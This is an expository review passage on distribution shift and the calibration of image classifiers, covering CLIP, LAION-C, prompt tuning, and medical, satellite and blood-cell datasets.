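Training on a mix of sources beats training on the same number of ImageNet images by 15 points under shift, and also beats training on ten times as many images from the larger ImageNet collection. Part of the difference arises because the mixed set devotes all its images to the 100 tested classes, while ImageNet spreads its images over a thousand, so the network using the mixed set trained on about ten times as many examples of each tested class. The comparison with CLIP also favors the mixed-set network, because CLIP has to handle any class a user can name.

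The same study concludes that data is not the only thing that matters. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, VGG-16, a convolutional design from 2014, scored 25% on sketches, while VOLO-D5, a transformer from 2021, scored 55%. Feuer and colleagues say that the linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy does not hold for all newer designs, even with the training data fixed. Fang and colleagues relied on that relationship to extend results from weak networks to strong ones, so their "almost exclusively" was too strong, although the evidence that training data is a major cause stands.

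### Which test counts as in-distribution

To calculate effective robustness, researchers nearly always use ImageNet's validation set as the in-distribution test, but for CLIP it isn't one.

Two of the CLIP models trained by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in 2023 show how a model's effective robustness can fall just because it gets better at ImageNet. The first was trained on LAION alone and scored 62.1% on ImageNet's validation images and 44.8% on ObjectNet. The second was trained on LAION and ImageNet's training set and scored 68.7% and 44.0%. Their ObjectNet scores are about equal, but any line that rises with ImageNet accuracy predicts a higher ObjectNet score for the second, so its effective robustness is lower.

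Suppose half the photographs in a shifted test set resemble ImageNet's and the other half resemble those in a web collection. Each network's accuracy on the test set is then the average of its accuracy on the two halves.

| Network | ImageNet test | Web test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network, strong | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| ImageNet network, weak | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| Web network | 65% | 65% | 65% |

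ImageNet accuracy alone predicts that the web network will match the weak ImageNet network at 50% on the shifted test, so the web network seems to have 15 points of effective robustness. But its average accuracy on the ImageNet and web tests predicts its 65% exactly, which leaves no effective robustness. Using only the web test can make an ImageNet network look robust in the same way. If web networks always scored the same on the web and shifted tests, one with 45% on the web test would score 45% on the shifted test, and the strong ImageNet network would seem to have 15 points of effective robustness by comparison.

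*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi et al., 2023) therefore predicts shifted accuracy from several in-distribution tests that together cover the training data of all the networks compared. The advantage of CLIP-like models shrinks under this measure. A network that never learned the particular patterns of ImageNet's photographs and labels loses less accuracy when those patterns change slightly. This could explain CLIP's result on ImageNetV2, which near-copies and drawings in the pretraining data could not.

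The correction matters for researchers studying where robustness comes from. Someone who just needs to classify sketches can ignore it and use CLIP, which is much more accurate on them, whatever the reason.

### LAION-C

ImageNet-C was also a fair test of how models handle unfamiliar images when they were trained on clean photographs, but many of the web images now used for training are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found LAION images that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions, and they suspect that models trained on such data have seen every realistic type of corruption.

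Their replacement uses six deliberately unnatural distortions, each at five levels of intensity. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. The others add stickers, geometric shapes, a checkerboard of light and dark squares, or digital glitches. The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set and are grouped into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take the test too. The full set has about 131,000 images.

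Li and colleagues give two measurements as evidence that LAION-C's images are less familiar to models than ImageNet-C's. The 58 models they tested did much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, where average accuracy stays near or above 60%. The features of LAION's images were also further from those of LAION-C (about 70 on a standard scale) than from those of ImageNet-C (about 40).

The first of these is weak evidence, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. Li and colleagues also set the top level so that either people or a particular vision transformer did no better than chance, which guarantees some difficulty. The distance is better evidence, but both figures include any difference between undistorted ImageNet photographs and LAION, so they don't isolate how unfamiliar the distortions are.

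LAION-C separates models more clearly than other shifted test sets do. Among nine models pretrained on LAION data, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on the others. For a human baseline, 19 students viewed distorted images for 2.5 seconds each and picked one of 16 classes, giving 11,400 answers. The best models matched or beat the best people, whereas people had usually won in earlier studies of this kind. However, the result concerns brief viewing of images that nobody sees in daily life.

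Every test set involves a trade-off between using realistic distortions and using ones absent from the pretraining data. A web-scale dataset probably contains any distortion common enough to matter to a camera maker, but good performance on a distortion strange enough to be absent is little evidence that a model can handle fog or motion blur.

### Calibration of vision-language models

All these experiments measured accuracy, so we can only infer how contamination affects calibration. Errors on familiar and unfamiliar images could cancel out in the ECE, as they did for common and rare dog breeds in the earlier example. If half of the sketches had duplicates in CLIP's training data (69% accuracy), half had no close match (35%), and CLIP had a confidence of 0.52 on all of them, the ECE would be zero. But CLIP would be overconfident by 17 points on the unfamiliar half. Computing ECE separately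 for each half would reveal the miscalibration.

The best recent figures for calibration across datasets come from *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026). They tested a CLIP vision transformer on ImageNet and ten other datasets, before and after prompt tuning. Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from a few labelled images (16 per class here), without changing CLIP's image or text network. They tuned on some of each dataset's classes (the base classes) and tested on both those and the rest (the novel classes). Their new method adds two penalties to the training loss of CoOp, a widely used tuning method. The table gives ECE for seven of the datasets.

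| Dataset | Zero-shot, base | CoOp, base | New method, base | Zero-shot, novel | CoOp, novel | New method, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.51% | 1.65% | 2.47% | 2.09% | 10.69% | 2.02% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 6.49% | 0.66% | 1.01% | 1.55% | 2.16% | 2.21% |
| Food101 | 1.57% | 3.66% | 0.30% | 1.83% | 3.03% | 0.87% |
| Stanford Cars | 3.74% | 3.73% | 7.10% | 3.31% | 11.73% | 2.10% |
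| FGVC-Aircraft | 3.03% | 25.70% | 4.96% | 6.55% | 30.44% | 10.64% |
| DTD (textures) | 4.53% | 12.17% | 2.42% | 6.86% | 20.82% | 9.31% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 8.35% | 1.75% | 4.90% | 9.12% | 11.88% | 11.15% |
| Average of all eleven | 3.58% | 6.35% | 2.93% | 4.43% | 12.45% | 4.79% |

Unchanged CLIP is best calibrated on ImageNet's base classes, so a study confined to ImageNet would overrate its calibration. Its ECE is more than five times as high on EuroSAT. Accuracy doesn't explain the differences. CLIP correctly classifies only 28% of the aircraft images in the base classes, with an ECE of 3%, but its ECE is 6.5% on Caltech101, where it is 97% accurate. Most of that 6.5% must be underconfidence, because the error rate is only 3%.

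Small test sets also contribute. DTD's usual test split has 36 images per class, or about 860 for half the classes. With 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model with CLIP's accuracy could have an ECE of up to 5% by chance, so the 4.53% for unchanged CLIP may be due entirely to chance.

Prompt tuning harms CLIP's calibration more on novel classes, where it makes the model overconfident, than on base classes, where Sharifdeen and colleagues find the model mostly underconfident. The new method reverses most of this harm. Its results on novel classes are convincing, with lower ECE than CoOp alone in nine of the eleven datasets, but CLIP without prompt tuning still has a slightly lower average ECE on those classes and is five points more accurate.

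The improvement on base classes is much less reliable. Average ECE falls from 6.35% to 2.93%, but the aircraft dataset alone accounts for more than half of that reduction, and ECE rises on five of the eleven datasets, including ImageNet. A paper that tested only on ImageNet's base classes would have reported that the method makes calibration worse.

Temperature scaling also gives mixed results on novel classes. It reduced CoOp's average ECE from 12.45% to 9.45%, but raised the average for MaPLe, which also tunes the image side, from 5.76% to 7.28%. MaPLe's ECE barely changed on ImageNet, from 1.93% to 1.95%, but rose from 11.24% to 19.11% on aircraft.

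Some of the apparent effect of temperature scaling in these comparisons may come from differences between training runs. Temperature scaling can't change a prediction, yet CoOp's accuracy on the base classes of the flower dataset is 90.0% without it and 97.7% with it, so the two rows must come from different runs. OpenAI also has not published CLIP's training images, so outside researchers can't check how many of the aircraft or flower images were among them.

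## What changes on medical, satellite and wildlife images

CLIP was less well calibrated on satellite images, which, like medical scans and camera-trap pictures, do not come from the web. Between 2025 and 2026, several teams measured calibration more widely on such images, and some well-known ImageNet results did not hold on them.

### How the images and labels differ

ImageNet's makers left out unclear photographs, but a hospital keeps every chest X-ray. It takes them under a fixed protocol, so the images look much alike and a network has to find a faint shadow in one of them. A camera trap takes a picture whenever something moves, even if the animal is half out of the frame.

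Medical tasks often have only two or three classes, which limits how low a network's confidence can go. The largest of K probabilities that sum to one is at least 1/K, so confidence can fall near zero with a thousand classes but not below 0.5 with two, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". If a new scanner cut a two-class network's accuracy to 40%, the network would be overconfident by at least 10 points at any temperature.

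The classes are also unequal in size, so an overall score can hide errors on the rare ones. As with the rare dog breeds earlier, a network can have an overall ECE of zero and still be badly overconfident on the few patients who are ill.

### Shifts between hospitals and cameras

For WILDS, a collection released in 2021, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues split datasets by where each image came from. Networks train on images from some hospitals or cameras. One test set contains other images from those same sources, and another contains images from sources not in the training data. The table shows how Roschewitz and colleagues used two of these datasets.

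| | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| Task | find tumours in patches of tissue | identify animals in camera-trap pictures |
| Classes | 2 | 182 |
| Test images from the training sources | 33,560 (hospitals 1 to 3) | 8,154 |
| Test images from new sources | 34,904 (hospital 4) and 85,054 (hospital 5) | 42,791 |

A network would encounter these shifts in use, but several things change at once. A new hospital may stain its slides differently and treat different patients. A new wildlife camera records a different background and different animals, so the class frequencies change along with the images. In Camelyon17, the two classes are equally common, which would not be true in a real laboratory.

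All 85,054 patches in the final Camelyon17 test set come from one hospital. With that many patches, the test measures a network's calibration at that hospital precisely, but it provides little evidence of how much calibration varies between hospitals.

### Underconfident networks on ImageNet

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet-50, ViT and Swin) on ImageNet before turning to medical images. BEiT and EVA are transformers that learned to fill in hidden parts of images before they saw any labels.

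The more accurate networks were worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. All three recent networks were underconfident, whereas Guo and colleagues had found in 2017 that networks were overconfident.

Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, so most of that network's error was in its overall level of confidence. It reduced ViT's ECE only to 0.021 and barely changed Swin's. Isotonic regression and spline calibration, which fit a whole curve relating confidence to accuracy, did better than temperature scaling on every network.

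Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence. One candidate is label smoothing, a common training technique that replaces the 1 in the one-hot label with

$$1-\lambda+\frac{\lambda}{C}$$

and gives each other class λ/C, where C is the number of classes and λ is a small number. With λ = 0.1 and a thousand classes, the loss is lowest when the network gives the true class a probability of about 0.90, even on photographs that it always classifies correctly. It would be underconfident by 10 points on those photographs.

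Underconfidence doesn't seem to be a fixed property of ConvNeXt, though. Pinto and colleagues had measured an ECE of only 2.87% for a ConvNeXt of the same size, also pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection. Differences in binning can hardly explain a gap this wide. The two teams may have used different published weights or prepared the images differently.

### How shift cancels underconfidence

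On ImageNet-C, the older networks' ECE rose with corruption severity, as in earlier studies, but the recent networks' ECE fell. On ImageNetV2, the recent networks' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original validation images, and the older networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

Hekler and colleagues attribute this to whether the network was overconfident or underconfident before the shift. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, which widens the gap between them in an overconfident network. In an underconfident network, accuracy starts above confidence, so the gap narrows until the two meet. The invented numbers below are for one underconfident network, with and without temperature scaling.

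| Images | Accuracy | Confidence, uncorrected | Gap | Confidence, temperature-scaled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86% | 77% | −9 | 86% | 0 |
| Mild shift | 74% | 69% | −5 | 79% | +5 |
| Heavy shift | 50% | 50% | 0 | 62% | +12 |
| Extreme shift | 30% | 37% | +7 | 49% | +19 |

If the gap has the same sign at every level of confidence, the uncorrected network's ECE falls from 0.09 to zero and then rises again. Its confidence still tracks changes in accuracy poorly, falling by only 27 points between the first row and the third while accuracy falls by 36. The ECE is low under heavy shift because two errors offset each other, and anyone who looked only at the ECE would conclude that the network becomes more trustworthy as the images get worse. The signed gap is less misleading because it rises steadily in both columns.

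The table also shows how temperature scaling can do harm by removing an error that would have offset the effect of the shift. In the experiments, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE on corrupted images by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. The three other corrections that Hekler and colleagues tried also worsened EVA's calibration at those severities.

ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shift. Temperature scaling still helped it on ImageNetV2 but not on ImageNet-A. Temperature scaling helped ResNet and ViT on both datasets, although their ImageNet-A results should be read with caution because the dataset's photographs were selected using a ResNet-50.

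### Four biomedical datasets

Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned four of the designs, starting from ImageNet weights, on breast ultrasound (780 images, two classes), chest X-rays of children (under 6,000 images, two classes), skin lesions (10,015 images, seven classes) and retinal scans (109,309 images, four classes). ResNet and ConvNeXt, the two convolutional networks, were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four datasets. This is the opposite of what one would expect if, as Minderer and colleagues suggested, convolutions worsen calibration.

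Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks suit medical images because these networks respond to edges and local texture, but they didn't test this explanation. The convolutional networks also made fewer errors, which may account for part of their lower ECE.

The correction methods also ranked differently on the medical datasets, where temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable, ahead of the isotonic and spline methods that had done best on ImageNet. The amount of data may be one reason. Hekler and colleagues had 5,000 images for fitting on ImageNet, while the standard split of the ultrasound dataset leaves 78. A flexible curve fitted to 78 images will follow chance variation that a single temperature mostly ignores. This can't be the whole explanation, because the retinal dataset has plenty of images.

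The test of distribution shift used skin-lesion images altered with 15 kinds of damage, some specific to the clinic, such as black corners or characters on the picture. On these images, ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's accuracy and calibration worsened least, but ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE throughout.

The same designs had shown a falling ECE on ImageNet-C, so design alone can't explain the different result on skin lesions. Hekler and colleagues attribute it to the training, especially pretraining on a great many similar images. Their account of the cancellation suggests a more specific reason, that fine-tuning on skin lesions may have left the networks with little underconfidence for the shift to cancel.

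It is unclear how far the advantage of convolutional networks extends. The comparison covers only two networks of each kind, and they differ in pretraining as well as design. The ultrasound test set has only 156 images, so even a perfectly calibrated network could have a measured ECE of about 0.10 by chance. The results agree across all four datasets, which is stronger evidence than any one dataset provides. That is a good reason to try a convolutional network on medical images, but not enough to rule out transformers.

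### Eight tasks with natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues used no software-generated corruptions. Their study covers a wide range of tasks, and only one of the medical ones uses chest X-rays.

| Task | Classes | What changes in the shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | the kinds of animal within each class |
| Entity30 | 30 | the kinds of object or animal within each class |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 2 | the hospital and its staining |
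| Chest X-rays | 2 | scanner, patients, share with disease |
| Retinal photographs | 5 | equipment, country, share with disease |
| EMBED (mammograms) | 4 | scanner |
| iWildCam | 182 | location and frequency of species |
| DomainNet | 345 | photographs replaced by clip art, paintings and sketches |

They compared ten post-hoc methods on these tasks. Two of the ideas behind them were meant to improve calibration under shift. Energy-based scaling (EBS) uses each image's logits to choose a separate temperature for it. Density-aware calibration (DAC) adjusts the temperature according to how far the image's features are from their nearest neighbours in known data. The two combined had achieved the best results on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

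On natural shifts, neither DAC nor EBS was a reliable improvement. DAC helped a good deal on the mammograms, made some methods worse on Camelyon17 and had little effect on the chest X-rays, Living17 or Entity30. EBS beat ordinary temperature scaling, but it had the advantage of being designed to be fit partly on photographs of textures unrelated to the task. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave temperature scaling the same photographs, it did at least as well as EBS, and they found no significant differences among the methods fit with the texture photographs.

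The choice of training loss made no consistent difference once a network had a post-hoc correction. Without one, ECE was lowest on seven of the eight tasks for networks trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which rewards spread-out probabilities. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of networks with ordinary training.

These gains often came with worse in-distribution performance. The trade-off appeared on five tasks (Living17, Entity30, Camelyon17, the chest X-rays and the retinal photographs) and was most obvious for the methods that used textures.

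### Where the trade-off comes from

The fitting procedure explains the trade-off for temperature scaling. Roschewitz and colleagues add about one texture photograph for every ten ordinary images and label each texture with equal probabilities for all classes. Confident predictions on textures then increase the loss, which raises the fitted temperature.

In the earlier example, a hundred images all have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct for 67 of them. The best temperature is close to 2, which gives a confidence of 0.67. Adding ten textures with the same logits and a label of one third for each class raises the best temperature to about 2.2 and lowers the confidence on every image to 0.63. The network is then underconfident by about 4 points on ordinary images. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 60%, it will be overconfident by 3 points instead of 7.

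The textures therefore seem to induce the kind of underconfidence that ConvNeXt had by accident. Roschewitz and colleagues don't describe the effect this way, but a single temperature applies to every image, so it can't lower confidence only on the shifted ones. This would also explain why the textures needn't resemble the images in the task. EBS gives each image its own temperature, so it could in principle treat shifted images differently, but its results were no better.

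The same explanation fits ensembles. The largest probability in an average of several predictions can't exceed the average of their largest probabilities. An ensemble of well-calibrated networks is therefore no more confident than its members are on average, and usually less, although it tends to be more accurate. Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibrating the members before averaging gave a lower ECE under shift, while calibrating the finished ensemble generally gave a lower ECE in-distribution. Calibrating the finished ensemble removes the underconfidence that averaging creates. Adding textures to the fitting data often made ensembles worse, possibly because it lowered their confidence too far.

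Several of these results agree with work on ImageNet. In both, ensembles were among the most effective methods, and temperature scaling fitted only on ordinary images left much of the error under shift uncorrected. However, elaborate corrections that beat temperature scaling on ImageNet had no consistent advantage here. The results also differ on pretraining, where Roschewitz and colleagues found a benefit that Minderer and colleagues had not.

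The study cannot show whether convolutional networks are better for medical images, because it averages results over several architectures. Its only wildlife dataset, iWildCam, was not among the five with a clear trade-off.

### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Before August 2026, almost nobody had measured calibration in models pretrained on satellite images. For *Beyond Accuracy*, published that month, Nils Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers on such models and found no calibration metric in any. (A different study from 2025, on training length, has the same main title.)

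Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, on four satellite and aerial classification datasets. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from ordinary photographs. The other used random filters as a baseline. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features. They then added simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five severities. The table gives average ECE for the two main groups, with the corruptions at severity 3.

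| Encoders pretrained on | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Cloud | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 84.7% | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary photographs | 83.9% | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

Encoders trained on satellite images perform as well on clean images as encoders trained on other kinds of images, but they are more overconfident under every corruption. Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite encoders' features changed less as the images deteriorated, which may explain why their confidence stayed high while their accuracy collapsed. This is a correlation across a small number of encoders, and the two groups also differ in architecture and training. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, also had stable features but was the least prone to confident errors.

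Convolutional networks had no clear advantage here. Among encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, a transformer, ViT-L/16, had the lowest ECE on clean images (0.020), compared with 0.030 for ResNet-50 and 0.048 for ConvNeXt. Another transformer, Swin-Tiny, was best under clouds from severity 2 onwards. This doesn't contradict the medical results of Hekler and colleagues, because the two studies differ in training as well as images. But it makes it less likely that convolutional networks have a general advantage on images from outside the web.

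The ranking of the encoders by ECE was less stable than their ranking by accuracy. Kendall's τ between the rankings on clean images and on clouded images at severity 3 was 0.07 for ECE, which means almost no agreement, and 0.39 for accuracy. Cutting the training data from 75% of the available images to 1% also changed the ECE ranking (τ = 0.28) much more than the accuracy ranking (τ = 0.75).

Shift may not be the only cause of the low agreement, because part of the clean ranking is probably noise. The clean ECEs ranged only from 0.020 to 0.064, and three of the four test sets have about 1,000 images. On a set of that size, a perfectly calibrated encoder with 84% accuracy could have an ECE of up to about 0.036 by chance. The rankings under cloud are more reliable, with a τ of 0.72 between severities 3 and 5. Whatever the cause, a clean test of this size is a poor way to choose the encoder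 that will be best calibrated under cloud.

Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, left the average ECE under cloud almost unchanged. The average conceals opposite effects on individual encoders.

| Encoder | ECE, clean | ECE, cloud severity 3 | Change after temperature scaling, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi-v2-300 | 0.062 | 0.59 | −0.066 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.020 | 0.21 | +0.007 |
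| Swin-Tiny | 0.064 | 0.09 | +0.069 |

Prithvi and Swin-Tiny have nearly the same ECE on clean images but behave in opposite ways under cloud, probably because Prithvi starts out overconfident and Swin-Tiny underconfident. Lehmann and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but the cancellation predicts that correcting overconfidence on clean images helps a little under cloud, while correcting underconfidence hurts.

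They also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents uncertainty about the classifier itself. This roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. The trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues saw on medical images seems to apply here too.

High confidence in wrong answers also defeats the usual safeguard of sending low-confidence images to a person for review. When the encoders rejected the 10% of images on which they were least confident, the gain in accuracy on the rest shrank towards zero as the corruptions became more severe.

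All the shifts in this study are simulated. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a 2026 benchmark that uses images from new regions, sensors and periods. It found that pretraining on satellite images brought no advantage in robustness under those real shifts either, but it measured only accuracy.

### Blood cells from other laboratories

A classifier that is very well calibrated on images from one laboratory can be poorly calibrated on images from another. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained linear classifiers on the features of 15 fixed encoders to sort white blood cells into five types. The training images came from one dataset, and the shifted test images came from three others made with different equipment. The average ECE was 0.004 in-distribution and 0.35 on the other datasets.

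| Treatment | Average ECE on the other datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| Temperature fitted on the original dataset | 0.32 |
| Features rescaled to suit the new dataset | 0.29 |
| Rescaled features and the original temperature | 0.25 |
| Temperature fitted with labels from the new dataset | 0.07 |

The classifiers were already calibrated on the original dataset, so testing on it did not reveal the problem. The best temperature for that dataset was close to 1 and changed very little. A single temperature fitted on the shifted images, however, removed most of the error. Sharma and Tapadiva conclude that each scanner or site needs its own correction, which requires someone to label cells there.

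The encoders' ranking by accuracy was unreliable as well. DinoBloom-L, an encoder made for blood cells, came first on the original dataset but tenth on the most shifted one, even though it had been pretrained on all three shifted datasets. Its first place meant little, however, because all the encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997 out of a possible 1 on the original dataset.

Sharma and Tapadiva found that simulated changes in stain and colour hardly affected DinoBloom, yet the model failed on images from a new scanner. A team that tested it only on altered copies of its own images would have thought it robust.

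Labels from the new site may not always be necessary. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that covariate shift leaves calibration intact on one condition, that the average true probability of a correct answer stays the same among images with the same confidence. The images themselves can change a great deal. They try to meet this condition by training with unlabelled images from the new source, which lowered the ECE in most of their tests on digits.

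The proof assumes the rule connecting image to label stays the same. A hospital with a different share of ill patients can break that assumption, and Dong and colleagues leave such label shift to future work. They did not test their method on medical images.

Class frequencies caused this kind of trouble for the blood-cell classifiers. A standard way to adapt to a new laboratory without labels is to rescale each feature by its mean and spread over a batch of new images. This improved the classification when there were equal numbers of each cell type. But neutrophils are the most common type in most people's blood, so they dominate the mean. When Sharma and Tapadiva used a realistic mix of cells, the same rescaling lowered the average F1 score, which counts both missed cells and false alarms, by 0.07. The rescaling in the table avoids this by giving each predicted cell type equal weight.
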